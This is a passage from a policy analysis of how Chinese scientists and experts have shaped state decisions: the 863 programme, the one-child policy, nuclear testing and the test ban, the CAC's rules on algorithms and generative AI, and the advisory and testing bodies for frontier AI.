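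An article on research decisions by Zhi, Su and two colleagues supports this reading. One of the colleagues, Peng Ru, has also studied scientists' impact on 863. The team interviewed officials and scientists and found that top leaders set the priorities, and that scientists then served as "inputs or policy tools" for carrying them out. The scientists' role later shrank because national strategy put more weight on commercial products and the management system allowed less risk. The article's detailed case is the coal sector, so it can't show what Deng was thinking in 1986.

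Scientists had more say over how the money was spent, within limits. Wen's *Exploring work*, a case study of 863, argues that officials gave up their own discretion but influenced the experts' decisions by controlling who sat on the committees. In the early 2000s the programme still had an "expert responsibility system", according to *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, but the ministry was also developing the government's own role in decisions.

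### Population projections and the one-child policy

Song Jian had more influence over China's birth limits than any other scientist. He was a Soviet-trained missile scientist, not a demographer, and specialised in cybernetics, the study of how to control systems. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser, whose backing helped Song rise to an influential post.

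A population projection starts with the number of people of each age, applies birth and death rates to get the next year's numbers, and repeats the calculation for each later year. A control engineer can instead choose a future population and work out what birth rate would lead to it. Engineers steer missiles in much the same way, and the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Song used identical formulas and changed only the inputs.

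In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy*, Greenhalgh (2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that between 1978 and 1980 Song adapted the work of the Club of Rome, a group known for warning that growth would exhaust the world's resources. In her account, he used it to redefine China's population problem as one that only a limit of one child for nearly everyone could solve, and he persuaded the leaders of this. She thinks the prestige and resources of defence science made this possible.

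The projections were weak because China had no reliable population data at the time. They also left out the limit's effects on families. Liang Zhongtang, a critic of the plan, argued in key meetings that having just one child would be unthinkable for many rural families, but he lost. In September 1980 the party publicly called on its members to have only one child.

In *Just One Child*, Greenhalgh describes a handful of aerospace engineers taking over population policymaking. Critics object that this gives the engineers too much credit. The government had campaigned for later marriage and smaller families since the early 1970s, and by 1979 officials were already encouraging couples to stop at one child. Greenhalgh's own account partly allows for this objection, since she says the scientific argument ended a political deadlock and allowed the leaders to adopt a strong policy, which some of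 them presumably already wanted.

But a strong policy did not have to limit almost everyone to one child. Song probably had little effect on the leaders' wish for fewer births and much more on how strict the limit was. This is still uncertain, because Marketplace relies on Greenhalgh and the UC Irvine page reproduces a magazine feature on her book, so neither independently confirms her account.

### Thirty-five years to change course

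The family planning commission, which enforced the limits, set up its first expert advisory group in 1984. Its 13 members came from universities, research institutes, official mass organisations and the commission itself. A successor committee operated under several names from 1987 to 2018.

The commission appointed people on both sides. Liang Zhongtang, Gu Baochang and Guo Zhigang favoured relaxing the birth limits. Tian Xueyuan and Zhai Zhenwu, who had helped introduce them in the 1980s, opposed this in the early 2010s. They argued in closed meetings and in the press. According to the study of 178 national committees, members with more political resources were more likely to influence the decision.

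In the early 1990s, births fell below the level needed to replace the population. The government kept the policy for another two decades, though with exceptions, such as for many rural couples whose first child was a girl. In November 2013 it let couples have a second child if either parent was an only child. In October 2015 it announced that all couples could have two children from January 2016, more than 35 years after Liang first objected.

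A committee can cause this kind of delay even if its members speak freely. Suppose half the members tell the commission that birth rates are now too low, and the other half say the figures are unreliable and births would surge without the limit. The commission can truthfully tell the leaders that the experts disagree, and the policy stays in place because nobody has made a clear case for ending it. If the commission needs the policy to justify its staff and budget, it has little reason to seek research that would settle the argument. The leaders may also feel less need for outside advice because they already have a committee of specialists. In this case, some of those specialists were also judging their own earlier work.

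The demographers who wanted the birth limits relaxed do well on the tests of influence, because they argued for it decades before it happened and opposed the agency that had appointed them. Researchers credit their advocacy with contributing to the relaxation of 2015. But China was also ageing, a new leadership had taken office, and the government had merged the family planning commission into the health ministry in March 2013, eight months before the first relaxation. The advice might not have succeeded without all of these changes.

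### Finishing the tests before a ban

Nuclear weapons scientists had a powerful patron in General Zhang Aiping until he left the party's military commission in September 1985. By then China had begun a pause in testing that lasted 30 months, according to Ray. The pause overlapped with a Soviet moratorium, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was pressing the United States to agree to a ban on all tests.

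This alarmed the scientists because they had not yet turned their research on smaller warheads into finished designs. In 1986 Deng Jiaxian, a leading bomb designer (no relation to Deng Xiaoping), was dying of cancer. He called his colleagues Yu Min and Hu Side to his hospital bed, and they wrote a report to the party's Central Committee. They warned that the other nuclear powers might soon no longer need to test, and that pressure for a treaty could then grow. They said China had to test faster and finish its small warhead before that happened.

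The scientists bypassed the bureaucracy by using personal contacts to get the report to Deng Xiaoping. The Central Committee approved it and provided the money, and testing resumed in June 1987. This is better evidence of influence than the 863 letter, since testing had stopped and the leadership was cutting military spending. However, Ray relies heavily on the scientists' own biographies, which were published from 2000 onwards and are likely to flatter them.

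In June 1993 about 25 Chinese experts discussed a nuclear test ban with American visitors at a weapons research institute in Beijing. The host, Hu Side, asked the Americans to keep the discussions out of the newspapers. The Federation of American Scientists has since put the visitors' notes online. According to NRDC's *The Comprehensive Test Ban*, the Chinese said they needed a few more tests to develop explosives less likely to go off by accident. They were unsure they could finish by 1996 but did not want to keep testing indefinitely. They said China would consider stopping by September 1996 if all the nuclear powers promised at least not to use nuclear weapons first.

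Once formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began in January 1994, people in the weapons complex argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign, though they did not oppose the treaty itself. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), count six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, more than double China's average pace. Two took place outside China's usual testing months, which suggests that the scientists were in a hurry. Officials similarly told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that China needed the tests to close the technological gap with the other nuclear powers.

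China's negotiators seem to have helped them gain time by insisting on the right to peaceful nuclear explosions and raising objections about inspections. In early June 1996 the government announced that it would conduct one more test and then stop, and the negotiators soon dropped their main objections.

### Why China signed

Some Chinese arms-control specialists had expected the ban. Shen Dingli (1993), writing in Fudan University's journal, analysed how the Clinton administration's support for a ban might affect China's tests and how China could respond. In January 1994 Zou Yunhua, a military officer who worked on arms control, called a ban "an inevitable development", and then served with China's delegation in Geneva. Scientists at the Beijing institute studied verification and met foreign experts regularly, so China had people who could negotiate the technical details.

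It is harder to show that any of the specialists persuaded the leadership to sign. China had declared in October 1993 that it wanted a treaty no later than 1996, before the negotiations opened and before Zou's article came out. The 1996 deadline isn't evidence of their influence either, because the US Congress had already chosen September 1996 as the end of American testing. Gill and Medeiros say the foreign ministry led the push to sign. The specialists probably made signing easier, and may have convinced some colleagues in the armed forces that resistance was pointless.

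China had many other reasons to accept the treaty. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had frozen its grants to China over the tests, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had protested about the risk to their environment. China had also called for nuclear disarmament for decades, so refusing would have been embarrassing, especially as most developing countries wanted the treaty. Zou's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* adds that China wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth and already had an effective nuclear force for self-defence. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, recalls "great pressure" from the United States (Sha (2014), in *US can untie the nuclear knot*).

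China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the second country to do so after the United States. The treaty can take effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China has never ratified it, which Sha blames on the United States' failure to ratify, and the treaty is still not in force. China's promise to stop testing is therefore easier to reverse than a treaty obligation would be. US officials have accused China of breaking that promise with a secret test on 22 June 2020, when, according to Weitz, a monitoring station in Kazakhstan detected two small events. China denies the accusation (CAPSS, 2026).

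The weapons scientists' advice to test faster probably made it easier for China to stop testing. By 1996 they had made much more progress on small warheads and had done most of the work a ban would have prevented, so China's leaders gave up less by accepting one than they would have ten years earlier.

### Advice to build and advice to restrain

Some weapons scientists also objected when the leadership took an interest in the neutron bomb in 1977. The bomb kills mainly through radiation and would have been most useful against an invading Soviet army. The scientists argued that China did not need one and that the work would disrupt more important research on small warheads. They gave way, and Ray suggests that they had too little political support to resist orders.

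In 1988 Liu Huaqiu, who had written the first classified study of the neutron bomb, argued publicly that it was too expensive and contradicted China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But Liu also wanted China to master the technology and keep it in reserve. China tested a design that September and apparently never deployed it. This outcome matched Liu's advice but also suited Deng, who was already limiting the nuclear programme.

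| Decision | What the scientists wanted | Access to the top leader | Fit with leaders' aims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 863 programme, 1986 | Build | Direct letter | Close | Deng's approval in two days |
| Faster nuclear testing, 1986 | Build | Personal contacts | Partial, since money was short | Tests resumed in 1987 |
| One-child policy, 1978–80 | A new state programme | Through a powerful patron | Close on fewer births | Adopted in 1980 |
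| Relaxing the birth limits | Restrain the state | Mostly through the agency in charge | Poor until the 2010s | Changes in 2013 and 2015 |
| Neutron bomb, from 1977 | Restrain, in some cases | Weak | Poor at first | Developed but apparently not deployed |
| Test ban, 1996 | Finish testing, then stop | Through the armed forces and foreign ministry | Close by 1996 | Signed but not ratified |

The one-child policy restricted families, but it gave the state a large new task and was expected to speed up economic growth, so officials were being advised to expand the state's work. Ending the policy meant giving up a programme that an agency had run for decades.

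In these cases, it is hard to tell whether the scientists succeeded because they had access to leaders or because the leaders were inclined to agree with them. The scientists who reached Deng quickly were offering him technology or military strength, and he might have been slower to answer a letter that asked him to give something up. The report on nuclear testing suggests that access mattered in its own right, because the official channels had become weak and the scientists succeeded by avoiding them.

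Advice to restrain the state succeeded only when the leaders had other reasons to accept it, and such restraint can end when those reasons do. Deng told the armed forces to be patient and stopped work on two types of battlefield nuclear warhead. Under Xi, China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2019 to 600 by 2025, according to US estimates cited by Tong Zhao in *The Bomb is Back* (2026). Zhao says many of China's nuclear policy experts are now excluded from the state's internal deliberations. In 2019 the head of the foreign ministry's arms-control department apparently did not know that the armed forces wanted the ability to launch missiles on warning of an attack.

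AI scientists can advise the state to build something or to accept a limit. A proposal to fund safety research or build a national testing centre may get a quick answer if it reaches the right leader. Stopping the training of more powerful models would mean giving up ground to China's rivals, but the test ban suggests that leaders could accept such a limit once China had nearly caught up and if its rivals did the same.

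## Tracing internet and algorithm rules back to their sources

China's top leaders decided on birth limits and nuclear tests themselves, but its rules on algorithms come from lower-level bodies, mostly the CAC. These rules are recent enough that a researcher can talk to the people who helped write them. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, did this for two sets of rules. The first took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, products or jobs an app shows each user. The second took effect in January 2023 and covers "deep synthesis", China's term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video.

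### Reading a rule backwards

Sheehan starts with the finished rule, breaks it into its terms and requirements, and traces each one to its origin through the four layers of the "policy funnel". In the real world, a new product or a scandal creates a problem. Party ideology and Xi's stated priorities shape how officials understand that problem. In the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over remedies. Ministries and party bodies then write some of those remedies into rules. Sheehan describes ideas as pinballing back and forth between the layers rather than passing through them in a neat order.

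Of the four tests of influence, this method mainly uses the search for distinctive wording, and it also tracks when that wording appeared. For example, the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐) appeared in state media only once every couple of months between 2014 and 2016. It became more common from late 2016, and several of the articles attacked one news app.

### The party's quarrel with a news app

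The app was Jinri Toutiao, made by ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. Toutiao chose stories to suit each reader's interests, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, soon replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website ran three articles in three days against recommendation algorithms. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

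The party-state did not need outside experts to suggest the central duties in the 2022 rules. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for giving a story prominence, and these duties respond to algorithms making that choice instead. Companies must "actively transmit positive energy", and their staff must be able to intervene in lists of trending topics to keep them in line with "mainstream value orientations". The CAC had already put similar duties into broader content rules in December 2019.

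Experts became involved when the CAC asked an industry alliance in early 2019 to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. A think tank under the MIIT led the committee, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners. In its first year the committee drafted a voluntary pledge for companies and technical requirements for news recommendation. The alliance turned the requirements into a certificate that companies could apply for.

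In December 2020 the party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (realistic fake images or sound made with AI) in a long list of subjects for regulation. Sheehan credits the CAC, a regulator rather than a scholarly body, with getting them onto the list.

### How the CAC drafts a rule

Most drafting happens behind closed doors, but Sheehan could reconstruct the usual steps.

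1. One of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus takes the lead and consults outside lawyers, engineers and companies, through anything from informal conversations to workshops and commissioned reports. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single rule.
2. Some of these experts write parts of the text. The regulator may put them in a formal "expert drafting small group", whose members it does not always name.
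3. The bureau circulates its draft within the CAC and then to other ministries.
4. The CAC publishes a draft for comment, often under its name alone.
5. It revises the text and sends it round the ministries again.
6. It issues the final rule, sometimes with other agencies as co-signatories.

The CAC chooses which experts to consult and which advice to keep, so consulting a hundred experts doesn't necessarily give outsiders much influence. The head of the lead bureau may rely on existing contacts, or prefer lawyers to engineers. The lead bureau also changes between rules. Sheehan infers from where the public had to send comments that the CAC's legal bureau drafted the first two sets of rules, and that its cybersecurity bureau drafted the later one on generative AI. An expert whom one bureau trusts may therefore have no say in a rule that another bureau drafts.

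The CAC knows a great deal about controlling online content but much less about machine learning. When ByteDance's representatives met CAC officials to discuss the company's algorithms, they reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language. The CAC therefore depends on outsiders for technical detail, including some who work for the companies it regulates.

Other ministries make changes too. The final rules on recommendation algorithms, from December 2021, included a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair business practices that was not in the August draft. China's competition authority had become a co-signatory between the two versions, and Sheehan thinks it most likely asked for the ban. Someone who compared only the two texts might have credited the change to public comments.

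### Article 20 and the delivery riders

Article 20 looks out of place in rules about online content and has no clear connection to the CAC's usual concerns. Under it, platforms that use algorithms to dispatch workers must protect those workers' rights, including their rights to pay and rest. The platforms must also improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay and working hours.

By 2020 about six million people in China delivered restaurant meals, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98% of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, set deadlines and calculated pay, and competition between them kept shortening deadlines and lowering pay. Sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a researcher at Central China Normal University, had spent years surveying the riders. They built on American work such as the anthropologist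 Nick Seaver's idea of "algorithms as culture".

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on this research for a long exposé, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described riders running red lights to meet deadlines, and one rider who was killed by a bus at a junction. The article went viral. Ele.me responded by letting customers wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible delivery time. Many commentators said these changes just shifted the burden onto customers. State media joined in the criticism.

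The following summer, on 7 July 2021, the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month seven agencies, led by the competition authority and the CAC, told platforms to set deadlines with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm", and to guarantee riders a minimum income. The CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms on 27 August. The riders' provision came after the July measures, though Sheehan is inconsistent about whether it was already in this draft or was added later, before December.

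Advisers who had worked on the rules told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had led to the provision. Such direct testimony is rare. Timing and motive also support this account, since the research and the article came first and protecting workers was not the CAC's job. The provision's wording is weaker evidence, because by August the CAC could have borrowed it from the State Council.

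The advisers, though, credited the article and the outcry rather than the sociologists. The sociologists had explained how the algorithms put pressure on riders, which may be why Article 20 names order assignment, pay and hours instead of just requiring platforms to treat riders better. But the subject became urgent only after a journalist wrote about it. The timing also helped, because Xi was campaigning for "common prosperity", a push to narrow the wealth gap, and regulators were already punishing the big platforms. If *Renwu* had run the same article in 2017, when the CAC still left much to companies' self-regulation, the riders might have got only the extra eight minutes.

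The state had no interest in hearing from the riders directly. Strikes had become more frequent in the years before the article, and police often detained their leaders. In early 2021 the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser.

Article 20 is binding but vague. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan says in its public filing that its system estimates four delivery times and uses the longest. Anecdotal evidence suggests that riders still work in gruelling conditions.

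### Tencent's new name for deepfakes

The deep synthesis rules began with face-swapping. In February 2019 an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. Two months later, legislators announced an amendment to the draft Civil Code banning such fabrications when they infringe a person's rights over their likeness. That August a face-swapping app became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese store, and by November the CAC had issued rules requiring labels on fabricated video and audio.

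Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, a film studio and a large games business, had reason to worry about the rules that might follow. In May 2020 its research institute published a report that called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for all AI-generated content and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term state media had never used. The report described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare, and urged governments to be tolerant and prudent. In January 2022 the CAC used "deep synthesis" in the title of its draft rules, although the Central Committee's list had used "deepfakes".

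A new term with a known date is close to the best evidence that wording can provide. But Sheehan could not find out how the term reached the drafters. Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it, or officials may have picked it up from the general debate.

The success may also have hurt Tencent. Its report had defined deep synthesis broadly to show how useful the technology was, and the CAC adopted a similarly broad definition that included text. Tencent may have helped turn a rule about fake faces into one about nearly all AI-generated content, although the CAC could have been planning this anyway. Despite the new name, the rules still ban fake news and require companies to "adhere to the correct political direction".

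The origin of the algorithm registry is harder to trace. Both sets of rules require companies to file details of algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, called for a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms that its agencies use. But Chinese regulators have long kept registers of many things, from construction projects to the colour of cars, and the CAC had set one up for blockchain services in 2019, so it might well have created an algorithm registry without either expert. If New York's directory was the model, the CAC changed its purpose from helping citizens monitor their government to mainly helping the government monitor companies.

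### The privacy law

Sheehan's sample covers only documents that mainly target AI or algorithms, so it leaves out the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Legal scholars were involved in that law for much longer than in the documents he sampled. In 2003 a State Council office commissioned Zhou Hanhua, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, to lead a team to draft a personal data law, and the team finished its draft in 2005. Other law professors, including Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University, later published their own drafts. The legislature's Standing Committee gave an official bill its first reading only in October 2020 and passed the law on 20 August 2021.

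The scholars' draft came about sixteen years before the law, so it is hard to argue that one caused the other. In between, data leaks and telephone fraud had made privacy a common public complaint, the leadership had turned against the big platforms, and the European Union had brought in a data protection regulation in 2018. Where the Chinese law resembles both the European one and a professor's draft, we can't tell from the resemblance which of them the legislators used. Experts can claim some credit for smaller changes. For example, they were among those who asked for the law to cite the constitution as its basis, and the legislators added this before the final vote.

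The law also affected the rules on algorithms. It bars companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices, and it requires them to let people opt out of personalised marketing. A week after the law passed, the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms with similar provisions. Departmental rules need a basis in higher law, and the law gave those provisions one.

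### How the generative AI rules became softer

Outsiders had wanted to add something to the rules on riders and personal data, but in 2023 most of them wanted to remove something from the rules on generative AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five days after the CAC signed the deep synthesis rules, and the CAC soon decided that it needed new rules. It published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compared this draft with the final text, which seven agencies issued in July.

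| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services for "the public", without a definition | Exempts research and internal use that does not serve the public |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Security assessment | Every service | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
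| Illegal output | Providers must stop it from recurring within three months | Providers must stop and remove it, with no three-month deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations | None in the rules themselves |
| Socialist values | Providers must uphold them | Providers and users must uphold them |

The CAC made concessions on cost and feasibility but not on political content, and some of its powers grew. Sun and Zeng note that inspectors can now demand the training data and algorithms themselves, whereas under the draft they could demand only descriptions.

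Scholars and companies both argued for lighter rules. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) describes a proposal by seven Chinese scholars to require security assessments only for services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. The final text limited the assessments in this way. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) history of Chinese AI policy, scholars held roundtables and published articles suggesting specific changes, while Baidu, which had just launched an invitation-only chatbot, quietly lobbied for similar ones. Sun and Zeng also list SenseTime, Xiaomi and other technology companies, and research institutes attached to bodies such as the MIIT. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun attribute the exemption for research and internal use to public comments.

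The experts did not all want the same thing. China Daily's *Experts' take on AI service management* (2023) carried three opinions two days before the comment period closed. Kang Tianxiong, a law professor, hoped the final version would lower the industry's costs. Chen Zhi, of a science policy institute, said there were doubts about whether developers could get consent from everyone whose personal information was in their training data. But Liu Feng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, focused on fraud, bias and fake news, and called for comprehensive standards and punishment of illegal acts. If the CAC had wanted to keep its strict draft, it could have found experts to quote in support.

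A rival explanation, from Zhang (2024) in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, is that the final text looks like a compromise after intense negotiations inside the government, in which supporters of AI development prevailed over those who wanted strict controls. The signatures fit this account. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other agencies also signed the final text, including the science ministry, the MIIT and the NDRC, the economic planning agency. The NDRC signed second, and the order partly reflects an agency's influence. The final text also cites the law on scientific and technological progress, which the science ministry oversees.

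These agencies had good reasons to push. China's economy had grown by 3.1% in 2022, its second-weakest year in at least four decades. American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. Companies also had experience of getting rules weakened. Zhang writes that the first draft of the E-Commerce Law contained eight detailed provisions on data protection, and that most were dropped after intensive lobbying.

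The CAC approved its revised text on 23 May, only 13 days after the comment period closed. It may already have known which clauses it would have to give up, but scholars and companies had been making their case since April. Economic pressure and pressure from other ministries probably softened the rules. Scholars and companies had more influence over which clauses changed, most clearly in the narrower security assessment.

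The line often quoted about this episode, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", comes from the title of an article by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan. The article appeared on 14 July, after the final text was public, so it cannot have caused the change.

### What experts added to the state's plans

In most of these cases, the party-state had decided what it wanted before outsiders had much influence. It wanted control over what people see online, and after ChatGPT it also wanted Chinese AI companies to catch up. Experts and companies then filled in the rules and often widened them. They supplied a name, a definition and possibly a registry, and they helped to remove duties that no developer could meet, but nobody got the political duties removed. Article 20 was the furthest from the CAC's own aims, and it took a national scandal to get it into the rules.

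Experts who want binding rules on catastrophic AI risk might do best to attach a requirement to a rule already in progress, as happened with the riders. For example, a test for dangerous biological knowledge could be easier to add to the next revision of the generative AI rules than to introduce as a separate regulation.

The scholars who won concessions in 2023 had Baidu and probably the economic ministries on their side. Experts who want heavier duties for frontier developers would be arguing against much the same coalition, so the 2023 episode is less encouraging for them than it looks.

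### What the method misses

A researcher who starts from finished rules sees only the ideas that survived. If the CAC consults a hundred experts and uses three of their suggestions, the researcher will find only those three. This method also can't identify experts who talked a regulator out of acting, or measure the influence of scholars' drafts of a general AI law, because there is no finished statute to trace back to them.

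The method also works best on unusual phrases. Researchers can search for "deep synthesis" and date it to a particular month, but a call for security assessments is hard to trace because anyone might have made it. The method therefore favours people who coin terms over people who argue for ordinary measures, who may well matter more.

Sheehan relied on newspapers, published rules and conversations with people involved. Internal reports are secret, so an official may have read a memo about delivery riders long before *Renwu* published its exposé. Advisers may also be more likely to remember a provision that outsiders inspired than one a ministry asked for. Outsiders have little evidence of bargaining between ministries beyond the signatures and the changes in the text.

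The two sets of rules may not be typical either. Sheehan thought in 2023 that debate over AI rules was unusually open, perhaps because the questions were technical and new, and ministries did not yet have interests to defend. By 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the government increasingly saw AI as a matter of national security. Provincial officials were reportedly screening investors before they could meet the leaders of DeepSeek, one of China's top AI developers, and some of its staff had handed over their passports. Officials who write rules for such companies may consult fewer outsiders, and those they consult may not be free to talk about it.

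## The bodies that advise on frontier AI: mandates, members and resources

At least eight bodies can advise the Chinese state on frontier AI. Some test models and one drafts national standards, but none is known to have the power to stop a developer from releasing a model.

### The advisory committees

The two oldest advisory bodies belong to the Ministry of Science and Technology. In November 2017 the ministry appointed a strategic advisory committee, led by the computer scientist Pan Yunhe, to advise on the national AI plan that the State Council had issued that July. The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, so the committee's main job was to help build the technology.

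The ministry set up a second committee, on AI governance, in 2019. Xue Lan has chaired it, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a member. In 2021 the committee published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the norms as the first significant appearance in policy of Chinese scientists' concern about catastrophic risk. But the norms were only guidance, and the CAC, not the science ministry, usually leads on AI rules.

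The World Internet Conference, an annual gathering that the CAC helped to found, has an expert committee on AI. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the committee has proposed a framework for frontier AI centred on the United Nations. The proposal is aimed at other governments and places no obligations on Chinese developers.

A newer advisory body, the national science and technology ethics society, covers a wider field. Academics founded it at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026, with the computer scientist Mei Hong as its first president. It will work on ethical standards and give professional advice, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). A national directive had called for such a body in 2022. The society took about four years to appear even with central backing, so a regulator for frontier models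 could take much longer.

### Who tests models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the MIIT. In *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) looked for Chinese organisations doing work similar to that of the American and British AI safety institutes, which are government bodies created to study and reduce AI risks. They listed CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory among the most promising counterparts on testing. CAICT's early tests covered topics such as gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, a standard set of tests. However, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, as *AI Safety in China #26* pointed out.

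CAICT invites companies to register their models, tests them, issues certificates and publicises the results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier round, from July 2025, that covered 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and the remaining one "controllable". That round named the companies, but CAICT reports most of its results anonymously, so the public usually can't tell which models did badly. A company that expects a poor result can also decline to register.

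CAICT has good access to both developers and government officials. It leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which includes most of the big developers, and a former vice minister of the MIIT chairs the alliance's strategic committee. A serving official from the ministry's science and technology department attended the alliance's plenary in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). CAICT's ties to developers are also a reason to doubt that it would press for requirements the industry strongly opposes.

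Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution led by Zhou Bowen, trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform. It also built a benchmark that checks whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with test results for Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers called this a significant step forward because the risks and methods were closer to British and American practice than those in earlier Chinese work. The laboratory also used the British institute's testing software. Concordia AI's newsletter is a major English-language source on all these bodies, but its coverage of the laboratory is not independent because the two have worked together.

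Zeng Yi directs the third tester, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which opened in September 2024. Singer and colleagues compare it to a safety institute for the city of Beijing. The institute appears to test Chinese models, and its researchers have studied loss of control and other catastrophic risks more directly than CAICT has.

None of the three has any clear right to see a model before its release. This matters because many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then test or copy the model, and the copies cannot be recalled if a danger is found later. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Triolo finds little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand early access to the models of Alibaba, DeepSeek or other companies, or that its findings automatically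 affect regulators' approvals. The laboratory also develops models, so it would be judging its competitors.

### The standards committee

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, comes closest to making rules. It sits under the CAC, which guided work on TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The framework had reached version 3.0 by September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

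In March 2026 TC260 created a separate working group for AI safety, a subject it had previously handled alongside others such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen chairs the group. Its four vice-chairs come from CAICT (Wei Kai), the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for security evaluation. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Days later TC260 published priorities that included agent safety, grading AI applications by risk, and personal data.

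TC260 can't punish anyone, but it has influence because its sponsoring agency, the CAC, can make TC260's voluntary standards compulsory in practice. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has used TC260 to keep its own influence while holding back from new binding rules. Geopolitechs also argues that much of the academic debate on AI governance has had limited effect on policy.

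The table leaves out staff and budgets, because reliable figures are scarce.

| Body | Sponsor or host | Leading figures | What it can do about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic advisory committee | Science ministry | Pan Yunhe | Advise |
| AI governance committee | Science ministry | Xue Lan, Zeng Yi | Advise and issue ethical guidance |
| World Internet Conference AI committee | World Internet Conference | Various experts | Make proposals, mainly to other countries |
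| CAICT | MIIT | Yu Xiaohui, Wei Kai | Test it, usually if the developer registers |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed | Zhou Bowen | Test it, without a known right to early access |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Works at city level | Zeng Yi | Test it, without a known right to early access |
| TC260 | CAC | Zhou Bowen, for AI safety | Write standards that the CAC may enforce |
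| CnAISDA | Tsinghua University, with government backing | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Represent China abroad, while its members do the testing |

### The people who wanted a Chinese safety institute

CnAISDA has less practical capacity than several of its members, but its founders include the best-connected Chinese experts who worry about catastrophic AI risk.

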